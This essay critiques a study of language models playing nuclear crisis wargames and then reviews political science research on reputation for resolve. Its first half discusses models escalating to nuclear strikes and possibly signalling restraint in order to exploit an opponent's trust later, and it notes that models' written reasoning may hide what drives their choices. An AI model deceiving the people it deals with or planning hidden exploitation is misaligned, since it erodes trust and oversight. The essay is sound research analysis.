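GPT-5.2 was much more restrained than the other models in open-ended games and about as aggressive as they were in games with deadlines. It lost all four open-ended games and won six of the eight with deadlines. This difference could conceivably be luck. If its six wins and six losses had been distributed at random across the 12 games, it would have lost all four open-ended games about 3 per cent of the time. Luck is a less likely explanation for the change in its actions. It reached level 450 or above in all eight deadline games, but in only one of six open-ended games, counting its game against itself twice.

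All three models escalated readily. At least one side reached level 450 in 95 per cent of the games and level 850 in 76 per cent. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. Nuclear strikes seldom made an opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after only 4 of 28 actions at level 450 or above. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once, on the fourth turn of a game.

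Accidents make the models look somewhat more aggressive than they were. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, points out that accidents could only raise an action's level of escalation. Accidents also caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars, and the totals for each model include them.

### Was Claude honest only when little was at stake?

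Payne describes Claude's signals as a cunning strategy. Claude's low-level actions mostly matched what it had announced, but its higher-level actions usually went further. The table gives percentages of its actions.

| Level of Claude's action | Matched its signal | Fell short of it | Went beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 200 | 84 | 13 | 3 |
| 200 to 500 | 27 | 3 | 70 |
| Above 500 | 40 | 0 | 60 |

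On this reading, Claude built trust while the stakes were low and exploited it once nuclear weapons came into play. But much of this contrast comes from how the study measured it. The study counted an action as matching if it was within 50 points of the signal. At low levels the steps are mostly 10 points apart, so Claude could announce a formal protest (level 3), send forces across the border (level 50) and still count as having kept its word. Above 200, the steps are nearly all at least 100 points apart, so going one step further than announced usually counted as a mismatch.

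Sorting the results by action also exaggerates the pattern. Suppose a player tosses one coin to choose a signal of 125 or 450, and another to choose an action from the same two values. Half of its actions at 450 would exceed its signal, half of its actions at 125 would fall short of it, and the rest would match. The player would seem to bluff at low levels and strike without warning at high ones, although it has no strategy.

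Accidents may have added to the effect. If Claude announced and chose level 175, but an accident raised the action to 350, it could be counted as a mid-level action that went beyond Claude's signal. Payne lists at least one action at the level it reached after an accident. Claude went beyond its signals on about 34 of its roughly 190 turns. If a third of the 46 accidents happened to Claude, they could explain up to 15 of those 34 turns.

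Claude probably tended to go further than it announced, but the table doesn't show that its honest signals came first, which would be necessary if they were meant to build trust. Payne also quotes an explanation in which Claude supposedly acknowledges the strategy, from turn 40 of an open-ended game against GPT-5.2, when Claude announced level 175 and chose 850. Claude wrote that its position was "catastrophic" and that accepting its losses would have effects around the world. It did not mention having earned GPT-5.2's trust. Claude was losing badly on the last possible turn and took a gamble, much as GPT-5.2 did in games with deadlines.

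The essay contains better evidence in another explanation that Payne quotes. Claude wrote that its opponent probably expected more restraint because of Claude's earlier responses, and that "this dramatic escalation exploits that miscalculation". Claude recognised its own reputation and used it. However, it wrote this when it was about to escalate, and a model that had held back for some other reason could have noticed the same opportunity.

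### The last three turns of Regime Survival

In the main example of GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation, it played Gemini in a game called Regime Survival, which had a deadline of 20 turns. Each side was told in its prompt that its opponent wanted to overthrow its government, that defeat could mean execution for its leaders, and that "all options must be considered". Payne writes that GPT-5.2 spent 18 turns building a pattern of restraint before it struck.

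| Turn | GPT-5.2's signal | GPT-5.2's choice | What happened | Latest turn Gemini could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 175 | 175 | 175 | 16 |
| 18 | 350 | 80 | 80 | 17 |
| 19 | 725 | 725 | 1000 | 18 |

On turn 17, GPT-5.2 announced that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward, and did so. On turn 18, it announced a nuclear threat but launched a conventional assault instead. On turn 19, it announced several tactical nuclear strikes and chose that action. An accident then raised the action by three steps to an all-out attack on cities, which ended the game.

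The paper is inconsistent about the last move. The main text and two footnotes give GPT-5.2's choice as 725, but three other footnotes give it as 1000. The lower figure is more plausible, because GPT-5.2 described its strikes as "strictly limited to military targets", which fits level 725 but not an attack on population centres. The main text also lists the turn as a signal of 725 followed by an action of 1000. The accident caused that whole gap, though the listing makes it look like a final deception.

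Gemini had to move before it could see the announcement of nuclear strikes. It had last seen GPT-5.2 make a nuclear threat and not carry it out. It concluded that GPT-5.2's threats were bluffs and predicted an all-out conventional attack.

Nuclear strikes had probably occurred earlier in the game. Gemini was playing Beta, which starts with the weaker nuclear force, but by turn 19 it claimed "95% nuclear superiority". Nuclear forces wear down mainly through nuclear combat, so if this figure is right, the two sides had probably been fighting a nuclear war for some time. Gemini also wrote on turn 8 of a Regime Survival game against GPT-5.2, possibly this one, that someone had already crossed the nuclear threshold.

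In its explanation for turn 19, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was losing territory, expected Gemini to launch a larger nuclear attack, and wanted to match that attack and force a halt before turn 20. It was therefore expecting another turn, and its explanation doesn't read like the last step of a plan to deceive. We also don't know whether the strikes it chose would have won the game without the accident.

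### How opponents misread the record

Opponents lost several deadline games after relying on GPT-5.2's past restraint. In a game about mineral deposits, Claude noted on the last turn that GPT-5.2 had launched conventional assaults for five turns in a row, and predicted another. The ordinary record in Claude's prompt went back only five turns. GPT-5.2 was behind and had no turns left to recover, so it used a tactical nuclear weapon and won.

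In another game, Standoff, Claude was close to winning on turn 11 of 12. GPT-5.2 had made a nuclear threat without carrying it out, and Claude took this as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve "may be cracking". Claude expected a nuclear test at most, but GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won outright. In First Strike, Gemini considered that GPT-5.2's repeated warnings might be hiding a real attack, but still predicted only a threat.

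These opponents treated past restraint as a habit that would continue. In Camerer and Weigelt's game, a careful lender grows more cautious as the last round approaches, and past restraint should likewise count for less near a deadline. In the Standoff game, Claude considered that desperation might overcome GPT-5.2's reluctance to use nuclear weapons, but it did not change its forecast enough.

Unlike a reputation for repaying loans, which helps a borrower get more of them, GPT-5.2's reputation for restraint made it safer for rivals to attack it. Territory went to whichever side escalated further, so a rival sure that GPT-5.2 would stay below the nuclear threshold could gain a lot by crossing it. GPT-5.2's larger nuclear force was little help in open-ended games because rivals did not expect it to use that force. This disadvantage of restraint comes partly from the scoring rule, and real states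 may not respond to restraint in the same way.

GPT-5.2's threats did little to deter opponents. It made 241 conditional threats, compared with Claude's 34. Opponents de-escalated after fewer than three in ten threats from either model. They learned to ignore GPT-5.2's threats because it often failed to carry them out.

A model that held back on purpose would therefore have lost territory while its opponent escalated, and might have lost the game before it could strike. A model trying to appear harmless would also have had little reason to make so many nuclear threats, unless it wanted opponents to believe that it always bluffed. Payne quotes nothing from GPT-5.2 that suggests such a plan.

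### A plan, or a response to the deadline?

In at least some other games, GPT-5.2 probably escalated before the last turn. Its average action in open-ended games was 78, and its median peak in deadline games was 900. If it had stayed at 78 until a single final strike at 900, its average over a typical 11-turn game would have been about 153. The actual average was 200.

Opponents rated GPT-5.2's resolve as "highly credible" in 67 per cent of their assessments in deadline games, compared with 43 per cent in open-ended ones. They wrote each assessment before seeing that turn's moves, so a strike that ended a game can't have influenced the ratings. GPT-5.2 must have seemed more resolute before its final strikes, either because of what it had already done or because of the scenario.

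In First Strike, GPT-5.2 chose level 950 on the fifth turn, with ten turns left before the deadline, so it had no time to build a long record of restraint. According to the prompt, the opponent was about to launch a nuclear attack and whoever struck first would probably survive.

GPT-5.2 seems to have responded to deadlines that the scenario emphasised, but not to the general limit on turns. In the two open-ended games that lasted 40 turns, turn 40 would have been the time to use any surprise it had been saving. When it played itself, neither copy went above level 125, although one was slightly behind. In the other game, its opponent, Claude, escalated on the last turn.

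Payne's own explanation for GPT-5.2's restraint also counts against a deliberate plan. He suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people rate highly, may have made the model reluctant to escalate until it faced certain defeat. If so, its opponents' surprise was a side effect of its training. The paper describes the pattern as either "intentional or an emergent property of deadline-induced transformation", but the essay states the claim without this doubt.

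### What would reveal a plan

As in the ten-round dilemmas, the clearest evidence that a model built a reputation for restraint in order to exploit it would be a plan written in advance. Payne quotes no such plan from the roughly 780,000 words of reasoning the models produced. He has published the full results, so other researchers can search for one. Finding none would not settle the question, because a model's written reasoning may omit what drives its choices.

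Experimenters could also change when a model learns about the deadline. If a prompt first mentions it on turn 15, the model cannot have been preparing for it during the first 14 turns. If the model is equally restrained on those turns when it does know about the deadline, it is probably not planning to exploit its restraint.

If a model's restraint depended on whether its opponent could see its record, that would be evidence of a plan. Opponents in these games always saw the recent record. Another version could test this by telling the model that a new opponent, with no access to the record, will take over for the last few turns. A model that was holding back only to influence its opponent's expectations should then have less reason to hold back.

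*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) comes close to testing whether the same ending occurs when the model has not built the record itself. In a ten-round game between two fictional countries, the prompt supplied the first nine rounds and the model chose only the last move. The model advised a country that had nuclear weapons ready to launch. Its opponent had none, so a launch would win the game without any risk of retaliation.

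GPT-5.2 launched in all 30 English runs when its country was losing, all 30 when the two countries were tied, and all 30 when its country was already far ahead. It could therefore choose an extreme move in the last round without having built a record or facing defeat. But its leaders expected a win, according to the prompt, and both sides had escalated steadily in the nine earlier rounds. The experiment can't show how GPT-5.2 would have used an opponent's trust. A closer test would replay turn 19 of Regime Survival with restrained and aggressive histories and compare GPT-5.2's choices.

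### Few games, different stories and assigned personalities

GPT-5.2 played only two games in each deadline scenario, and a few more could change the results for any one scenario, because a model can choose differently when it faces the same situation again. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models single decisions in scenarios written by experts and asked each question five times. On questions about how far to escalate, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 was slightly more consistent, at 47 per cent, but on 21 per cent of the questions it chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

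King's College London highlighted the "deadline effect" in its summary of the study, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). But Payne did not separately compare the same scenarios with and without deadlines, and he acknowledges that he cannot fully isolate the effect. The deadline games included threats of execution and imminent nuclear attack, while the open-ended games were about alliances and rising powers.

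The game about mineral deposits comes closest to testing a deadline without such threats. GPT-5.2 peaked at levels between 450 and 725 in its two games there, compared with 725 to 1000 in Regime Survival and 950 to 1000 in First Strike. A deadline may therefore have been enough to take it across the nuclear threshold, and the more alarming scenarios may have pushed it further. Payne also mentions that GPT-5.2 de-escalated in First Strike without an enforced deadline. That would be a useful comparison, but the paper's list of open-ended games does not include First Strike.

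Jensen and colleagues tested alarming language more directly by adding sentences saying that a state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was an option. With these sentences, GPT-5.2 chose nuclear threats or nuclear use 4.2 percentage points more often. This increase is small compared with the change in the crisis games, so the wording alone may not explain that change. However, the comparison is limited because the model was answering a single question rather than playing a losing game with more turns ahead.

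The prompts also make it hard to tell whether the models would have cared about reputation without prompting. The models had to rate their opponent's credibility in the reflection phase of every turn, and several scenarios included a warning that backing down would damage their own credibility. Payne nevertheless describes the models as raising credibility and reputation spontaneously.

The program also assigned personalities. Alpha's leader was cautious and worried about looking weak, while Beta's was dramatic, cunning and unpredictable. On the first turn of one game, Gemini wrote that its "intuitive with bravado" style was a tool it used intentionally. The phrase came from its briefing, and Gemini had not yet done anything to earn a reputation. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its distinctive behaviour in either role. This is good evidence that the models differ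 from one another, but not that they would have thought about reputation without the prompts.

Making the models write out so much reasoning across the three phases may have changed the behaviour the phases were meant to reveal. When Touchent told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write out all its analysis in English, its launch rate in the game it was already winning rose from 40 to 93 per cent.

### What can models playing wargames tell us?

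In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue against using such games to understand nuclear crises between people. They say wargames exist to study human judgement, so a game between language models can teach us only about the models. Even then, researchers can't easily tell why a model made a particular choice. That difficulty is a good reason to be cautious about GPT-5.2's supposed plan, because the main evidence for it is a sequence of moves and some written explanations.

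Panda and Reddie also suggest that models escalate because of their training data. Books and articles on nuclear strategy discuss threats and resolve far more than ways to end a war or accept defeat. Governments also tend to exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, and their private doubts are less likely to reach the training data. This may explain why no model made a concession, but it does not explain why GPT-5.2 was so restrained in open-ended games. They also say Payne links human-feedback training to escalation, but his hypothesis is that this training made GPT-5.2 more reluctant to escalate.

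In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) reply with a different explanation. They ran a wargame in which AI players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. When the players set their own goals, they found ways to avoid war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

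League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in more than one way. They propose a few hundred runs with one fixed model, varying whether it has an assigned goal and whether it chooses from a menu. Varying whether the game has a deadline and whether the record is visible would also test whether a model holds back to exploit its reputation later.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated Payne's tournament with later models. Some later models have been tested on single decisions, but those tests give them no chance to build a record. In Touchent's English runs, Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90 per cent of runs when it was losing and never when it was tied or ahead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 97 per cent of runs when it was losing, 93 per cent when it was tied and 40 per cent when it was ahead. The older Claude Sonnet 4 never chose all-out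 nuclear war in Payne's games, where its opponent also had nuclear weapons.

Jensen and colleagues used scenarios with no winner. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers about escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The difference between the two studies' results fits League and Dawson's suggestion that models escalate when they have an explicit goal to win, though the studies also differed in the options they offered and in whether the opponent could retaliate.

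## Reputation for resolve: the evidence from states and leaders

In Payne's simulated crises, opponents treated GPT-5.2's past restraint as a guide to what it would do next. Governments have long feared that their rivals judge them the same way. *What American Credibility Myth?* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2016) recounts a 1965 US Defense Department memo that attributed 70 per cent of the case for staying in Vietnam to protecting America's reputation. If rivals ignored past conduct, most of the memo's case for staying was mistaken.

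Political scientists have used archives, statistics on past disputes and survey experiments to study whether governments infer resolve from past conduct, and whether a country that stands firm faces fewer challenges later.

### Why fight over a place that doesn't matter?

The American economist Thomas Schelling argued that a country's commitments are interdependent, so its conduct in one dispute affects whether others believe its threats and promises elsewhere. On this view, the United States' decision to fight in Korea also gave Soviet leaders evidence of how it might respond in Berlin. Schelling called a reputation for action "one of the few things worth fighting over" (quoted in Maeda (2024), *Reputation as a Means of Deterrence and Compellence*, a review for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies). He thought the reputation America gained in Korea justified the loss of 30,000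 American lives.

Bayes' rule shows when fighting for an ally is informative about resolve. Suppose a Soviet leader thinks the United States is equally likely to be resolute or irresolute. If the ally is valuable, a resolute America might defend it nine times in ten and an irresolute one eight times in ten. A decision to fight would then raise the leader's estimate that America is resolute only from 50 to 53 per cent. If the ally has little value, and a resolute America would defend it six times in ten but an irresolute one only once in ten, the estimate would rise to 86 per cent.

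Schelling's argument therefore gives governments a reason to fight over places that matter little in themselves. But an irresolute government may fight there too, just to look resolute, as Brian Blankenship notes in Debs, Blankenship and colleagues (2023), *Roundtable Review 14-12*, a discussion of a book on leaders' reputations. The more often irresolute governments do this, the less others can infer about a government's resolve from its decision to fight. The same happens in Kreps and Wilson's game when a weak chain starts price wars to look strong.

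The argument also requires resolve to carry over from one dispute to the next. In the strongest version of the argument, resolve carries over between opponents, regions and issues, so giving way to one country over territory in Asia encourages another to make demands in Europe.

### Mercer: character or situation

Jonathan Mercer challenged this reasoning in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), which examines crises over Morocco in 1905–06 and 1911 and over Bosnia in 1908–09. He drew on a psychological finding that people tend to attribute behaviour they dislike to the other person's character and behaviour they welcome to the situation. Only an explanation based on character supports a prediction about how someone will act in the next crisis.

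The same act can therefore have different effects on allies and adversaries:

| What a state does | How its adversary explains it | How its ally explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Stands firm | Character: it is resolute | Situation: it had no choice, or its own interests were at stake |
| Backs down | Situation: it was under pressure | Character: it is irresolute |

Mercer concluded that fighting for a reputation is futile. On this account, a government cannot earn its allies' confidence by fighting for them, because they will attribute its firmness to circumstances. It also loses little by giving way to an adversary, who will attribute the concession to their own pressure.

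Another political scientist, Dale Copeland, questioned how Mercer applied the psychology. As Maeda explains, the prediction for allies assumes that they see each other as outsiders. Members of a long-standing alliance may instead think of themselves as one team, and an ally could then attribute its partner's firmness to good character after all.

Mercer's theory, unlike Schelling's, predicts that adversaries will be no more likely to challenge a state because it has recently backed down. Both theories predict that adversaries will avoid states that have stood firm, so evidence of that would not distinguish them.

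### Press: power and interests

In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press argued that governments judge a threat by whether the other side has the power to carry it out and enough at stake to want to. He studied how German leaders judged Britain and France before the Second World War, and how American and British leaders judged Soviet threats in the crises over Berlin and Cuba between 1958 and 1962.

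Press found that when officials in these cases discussed what the other side would do, they talked about the military balance and the interests at stake, and did not base their predictions on whether the opponent had backed down before. The cases should have favoured Schelling's view that past conduct shapes expectations, because Britain and France had repeatedly given way to Hitler, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had set a deadline over Berlin and let it pass. If that view were right, officials should have mentioned this conduct often.

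In 1977, Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing reported "massive evidence" that leaders believe others draw conclusions from their conduct, but "little evidence" that leaders draw such conclusions about their opponents. Ted Hopf found that Soviet leaders did not use American behaviour in peripheral regions to predict what the United States would do in Europe or East Asia. Shiping Tang went further and called the concern with reputation a "cult".

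Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo suspect that the sceptics looked for reputation in the wrong place. If reputation doesn't exist and leaders worry about it only because they share a cult of reputation, then many experienced people must be wrong about how their counterparts think, which would be odd given that they do the same job themselves.

### The crises that never happened

An effective reputation for resolve prevents challenges, and challenges that never happen leave no crises for historians to study. Suppose 100 governments each want something from the same country. Eighty want it moderately and will demand it only if they expect the country to give way. The other 20 want it enough to demand it whatever they expect. If the country stands firm, half of the moderate challengers and a tenth of the determined ones drop their demands.

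With a weak reputation, the country faces all 100 challenges and wins 42 of them, or 42 per cent, by standing firm. If its reputation is strong, it faces only the 20 determined challengers and wins 2, or 10 per cent. To a historian who studied only the crises that occurred, the strong reputation would look useless or even harmful, although it had prevented 80 crises.

A related problem is that the sceptics' archival evidence may miss some of reputation's influence. Before a crisis, a government has little to judge an opponent by except its past conduct. Once the crisis begins, officials can discuss troop movements and what negotiators say, but past conduct may already have shaped their view of what the opponent cares about. An official who says that France has no interest in fighting for a distant ally may seem to be talking only about interests, but may believe this because France gave way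 last time. Press accepted that this would count as an effect of reputation, but he mostly looked for explicit references to past crises.

*Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics* (Renshon, Dafoe and Huth, 2018) adds that officials seldom write down what everyone present already knows. The missing references in Press's documents are therefore weaker evidence against reputation than they seem.

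Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo cite Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982. Foreign Minister Nicanor Costa Méndez pointed to a British record of negotiating instead of fighting, from the Suez crisis of 1956 to Rhodesia, where Britain had abandoned 600,000 of its subjects. Argentine leaders discussed this record before they invaded. A historian who read only the papers from the weeks between the invasion and the arrival of the British fleet would have found no direct evidence that the record mattered.

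One chosen example cannot show how often this happens, and a minister may cite history to justify a decision made for other reasons. The theory may also become impossible to refute. If silence about the past is consistent with reputation mattering, then documents written during crises are weak evidence for or against it. However, the argument does imply that officials should mention an opponent's past more often before a crisis than during it. Historians could test this by comparing a government's papers from before and during a crisis.

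*Doubling Down on Reputation* (Pfundstein Chamberlain 2016) defends a study of American threats between 1945 and 2007. In crises, the United States always followed through on threats meant to make another state change its behaviour. Yet after the Cold War such threats failed more often than they succeeded, and she concludes that carrying out one threat is not enough to make the next one work. This is good evidence against the simplest version of Schelling's argument. But because the United States broke none of these threats, the record cannot show what harm breaking one would have done. Some governments may also have given way before the United States threatened them.

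### What happens to countries that back down?

In a 2015 statistical study, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo counted how often each country faced a new challenge, including years in which nothing happened, to avoid looking only at crises. They used a dataset of 2,332 militarised disputes between 1816 and 2001, ranging from threats and border violations to wars. For each pair of countries in each year, they recorded whether one started a dispute with the other.

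Recording who started each dispute matters because a country that has backed down may look for a fight to restore its image. In 1975, shortly after the fall of South Vietnam, President Gerald Ford responded forcefully when Cambodia seized an American container ship, the *Mayaguez*. A count of all disputes would have lumped such efforts together with challenges from others.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo based their measures of reputation on two kinds of conduct they considered unambiguous. A country earned a bad reputation by yielding without using force, and a good one by using force and winning. They left out stalemates, compromises and defeats in war, which observers could interpret differently. A country that yielded in 1950 would have a bad-reputation score of 1 in 1951, falling to 0.5 in 1956 and 0 from 1961 onwards.

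The main estimates compare a country that acted this way the previous year with one that had not done so in the past ten years. Most adjust for the two countries' military and economic strength, alliances, distance and political systems, and for how many disputes the possible target had recently been in.

| Past conduct | Estimated effect on new challenges |
|---|---|
| Yielded, any challenger | More than twice as likely |
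| Yielded, leaving out the country it had yielded to | About 60% more likely |
| Yielded over territory, new challenge over territory | More than 15 times as likely |
| Fought and won | About a third less likely |

The first result contradicts Mercer's theory, which implies that adversaries do not hold a retreat against a country. It agrees with Tingley and Walter's laboratory game, where challengers were more likely to enter after seeing a defender back down. The second result suggests that governments learn from disputes in which they took no part. The very large effect of yielding over territory suggests that a reputation is fairly specific to an issue, because yielding in other kinds of dispute had a much smaller effect on later territorial challenges, and that effect could have been due to chance.

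Pfundstein Chamberlain objects that Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's study measures who won earlier disputes, not what anyone believed about the winners. A country might yield because it is weak and face new challenges for the same reason. The study's controls for strength help, but they miss weaknesses such as a divided government or an army in poor condition. In one version of the analysis, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo compared each pair of countries only with itself over time, and yielding still predicted more challenges. Lasting differences between countries therefore can't be the whole explanation, but a temporary weakness could still have led to both the yielding and the later challenge.

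Another possible explanation for the result on territory is that neighbours of a country that gives up one piece of land may want more, whatever they think of its resolve. The 60 per cent effect among uninvolved countries is better evidence of reputation because it excludes the original rival, although these countries may also have noticed the country's weakness.

The study also does not show that fighting is generally beneficial. Its measure of good reputation includes only countries that fought and won, but a government deciding whether to fight doesn't know whether it will win. The 2015 results support the claim that backing down has harmful consequences more strongly than the claim that war is a good way to avoid them.

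### Does a new leader start afresh?

A country can lose a bad reputation by changing its government if the reputation belongs to the leader, but if it belongs to the country, the next leader inherits it. In the historical data, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found no clear difference between leaders who had backed down themselves and those whose predecessors had.

Renshon and colleagues separated the two in an experiment. In August 2014, 1,804 Americans recruited online read about a territorial dispute between Country A and Country B. The researchers randomly varied four details:

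- whether Country A had stood firm or backed down in earlier disputes with Country B
- whether its current leader had been in power then
- whether its leader had complete control over foreign policy or very little
- which country was stronger.

Participants then estimated whether Country A would back down this time. The effect of its past is

θ = P(firm now | firm before) − P(firm now | backed down before)

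which would be zero if participants ignored the past. On average, they gave Country A an 80 per cent chance of standing firm if it had done so before and 35 per cent if it had backed down, so θ was 45 percentage points. It was about the same whichever side was stronger.

Renshon and colleagues treated the effect of past conduct that remained under a new leader as the country's reputation, and the extra effect under the same leader as the leader's own. When leaders had complete control over foreign policy, the effect under a new leader was still 28 points. Keeping the same leader added 24 points, compared with 16 when leaders had very little control. Participants therefore held even a nearly powerless leader partly responsible for the country's past.

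Readers can easily give weight to past behaviour when a short text about two unnamed countries tells them little else. A second experiment used a long, realistic account of a confrontation between the United States and Iran, and past firmness still raised the estimate of Iran's resolve from 32 to 66 per cent. The leader's own reputation mattered less here, adding 11 points when the leader had high influence and 5 when the leader had low influence.

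These experiments provide the direct evidence about beliefs that the dispute data lack. However, the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and the researchers told them whether a country had "stood firm" or "backed down", which a real government often has to decide for itself. Renshon and colleagues are more confident that the effect exists than that it is this large in world politics.

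### Khrushchev's view of two presidents

Danielle Lupton argues that individual leaders matter more than these results suggest. In *Reputation for Resolve* (Lupton, 2020), she proposes that a leader's first words and actions in office have the greatest effect, because observers know least about the leader then, and that the impression they form is hard to change with later evidence.

In one of Lupton's experiments, participants dealt with a foreign leader over several stages and chose which information to read. A leader who seemed tough at first kept much of that reputation at the third stage, even after mixed signals. The order of the evidence shouldn't matter when a leader's type is fixed, so the participants may have given too much weight to first impressions.

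Another explanation, which Kathleen Powers points out in the roundtable by Debs and colleagues, is that some first impressions may have lasted because participants stopped looking for new information. Nearly 87 per cent looked at what the leader had said in the first stage, but only 60 per cent looked at the leader's behaviour in the second and 45 per cent in the third. The same could easily happen in a foreign ministry, but the experiment therefore does not show how everyone would react to later evidence if they saw it.

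Lupton also used translated Soviet documents to trace what Khrushchev thought of two American presidents. Khrushchev based his early view of Dwight Eisenhower partly on Eisenhower's record as a general in the Second World War, and came to see him as resolute. John F. Kennedy made strong statements about Berlin but did not follow them with decisive action, and he hesitated during the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961. Khrushchev concluded that Kennedy lacked resolve, and changed his mind only after Kennedy repeatedly responded firmly, up to and including the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

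Press had studied the same confrontations over Berlin and Cuba and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. This may be partly because he examined how Western leaders judged Khrushchev, while Lupton examined how Khrushchev judged them. She also followed his opinions between crises, when references to past conduct should be easier to find in the documents. Her evidence is good support for the claim that Khrushchev judged each president by his conduct, but weaker support for the claim that these judgments caused his decisions. As Powers notes, a leader who retreats may emphasise the opponent's toughness to justify the retreat.

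Lupton concludes that leaders damage their reputations when they talk tough and then fail to act, but her experiments don't clearly support a special penalty for bluffing. According to Blankenship, participants thought less of leaders who backed down, but of those leaders, they rated the ones who had spoken firmly as more resolute. A broken threat might instead harm a leader's reputation for honesty. If so, others would discount the next threat but not conclude that the leader will never fight.

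*How Contextual Factors Influence Leader-Specific Reputations*, a chapter of Lupton's book, reports that only two background facts consistently affected how participants judged a new leader: the state's reputation and its interest in the dispute. In a separate study of the timing of crises, she found that firm responses reduced the risk of further aggression for both leaders and states.

### Past conduct is one clue among several

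Observers can judge resolve from both past conduct and present interests, though Schelling's critics often presented the two as rival explanations. Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo (2019) measured the influence of both in *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?*, using a conjoint experiment. They described countries by several features and varied all of them at random, which let them estimate the effect of each feature separately.

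To judge a country's resolve, ordinary citizens relied heavily on its capabilities, its stakes, the signals it sent and its past actions. They also considered democracies less resolved than autocracies, although a prominent theory holds that democracies make more credible threats because voters punish leaders who bluff. In a related experiment, a group of elite decision makers agreed with the public about democracies and about how to interpret costly signals. This makes surveys of the public less likely to be misleading about how officials think, but the study does not highlight agreement on how much past actions matter, which is the point in dispute.

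Pfundstein Chamberlain distinguishes between a country's willingness to start a military action, its willingness to bear the costs, and its willingness to inflict violence on the other side. A country's past conduct can give it a strong reputation for one of these and a weak reputation for another.

Both sides of the debate cite Saddam Hussein. In 2003, he refused American demands even though, according to Pfundstein Chamberlain, he believed that the United States would attack. She takes this to show that a reputation for carrying out threats was not enough to make him comply. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo reply that he relied heavily on America's past conduct. He had seen the United States leave Lebanon after the killing of its marines in 1983, stop short of Baghdad in 1991, withdraw from Somalia and avoid casualties in Kosovo. He concluded that the United States would not accept the losses needed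 to overthrow him.

These accounts are compatible. Saddam judged America by its past, but he looked at how it had reacted to casualties, not at whether it had carried out its threats. Another air strike to prove that America meant what it said would have done little to change his mind, and might have confirmed his belief that it preferred to fight from a distance.

Goldfien, Joseph and McManus argue in *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation* that a leader's domestic choices can also influence their international reputation, perhaps as much as past foreign policy does. A government that tries to manage its reputation through military action alone may therefore neglect much of what foreign observers are watching.

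### When fighting uses up resolve

In the chain-store game, a price war costs the chain money but does not change its type. A long war can change a country's type, as soldiers die, money runs out and voters turn against the next intervention. *Dovish Reputation Theory* (Schwartz 2022) argues that fighting can make a public weary of war, and that foreign governments notice this and lower their estimate of the country's resolve.

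He tested the argument with surveys of the public and of members of the British Parliament, statistics on election manifestos and military disputes, and case studies of the First World War and the first war against Iraq. He agrees with Schelling's supporters that backing down damages a reputation, other things being equal. But the damage from war-weariness can equal or exceed the benefit of not backing down.

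Whether fighting a war hurts a country's reputation for resolve depends on what it is compared with. Suppose observers give a country a 50 per cent chance of standing firm in its next dispute. If it backs down now, they lower their estimate to 30 per cent, and if it fights, they raise it to 70. If they then see protests against the war and lower the estimate by 25 points, to 45 per cent, the country's reputation is worse than before the war but better than if it had backed down. Backing down would have been better for its reputation only if war-weariness lowered the estimate by more than 40 points. This comparison leaves out the lives and money lost in the war.

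Schwartz expects more war-weariness when the aim is to overthrow a government, when few direct security interests are at stake, when the costs are high or when the country loses. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Reluctance to Back Down Is No Reason to Fight* (2026) gives the Vietnam War as an example of the backlash he describes. These conditions create a problem for Schelling's argument, because fighting reveals the most about resolve when little else is at stake, which is also when the public is most likely to regret it.

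The foundation's article discusses the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in 2026. Nadia Schadlow, a former deputy national security adviser to Donald Trump, suggested that Trump may have been thinking of the criticism he received for promising to support Iranian protesters and then not acting. She expected the attack to strengthen deterrence. Under Schwartz's theory, it could weaken deterrence instead, because polls already showed fairly strong American opposition to the war. In March 2026, when the article appeared, it was too early to tell which was right.

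### After the fall of Kabul

The American withdrawal from Afghanistan in August 2021 gave researchers a chance to study a very public retreat. Many politicians said it would embolden China and Russia, and some later blamed it for Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Many scholars expected less damage. An essay in War on the Rocks argued that the withdrawal could show Washington was serious about Asia, and that America's reputation for being willing to use force should survive.

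Myrick and Marble (2026), in *Foreign Policy Failures and Global Attitudes Towards Great Powers*, used a global poll that happened to be under way when Kabul fell on 15 August 2021. They compared the answers that 17,258 people in 24 countries gave in the 30 days before and after that date. Approval of American leadership fell by about 4.7 percentage points. It had risen by 12 points when Joe Biden replaced Donald Trump earlier that year. Approval of Russian and Chinese leadership did not rise in response to the fall of Kabul.

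The question was whether people approved of America's leaders, not whether they expected America to fight. Someone who disapproved of the chaotic evacuation might not have doubted America's resolve. Duck of Minerva's *Will Afghanistan Hurt U.S. Credibility?* similarly argues that withdrawing as promised could help Biden's reputation for keeping his word, even if the evacuation hurt his reputation for competence.

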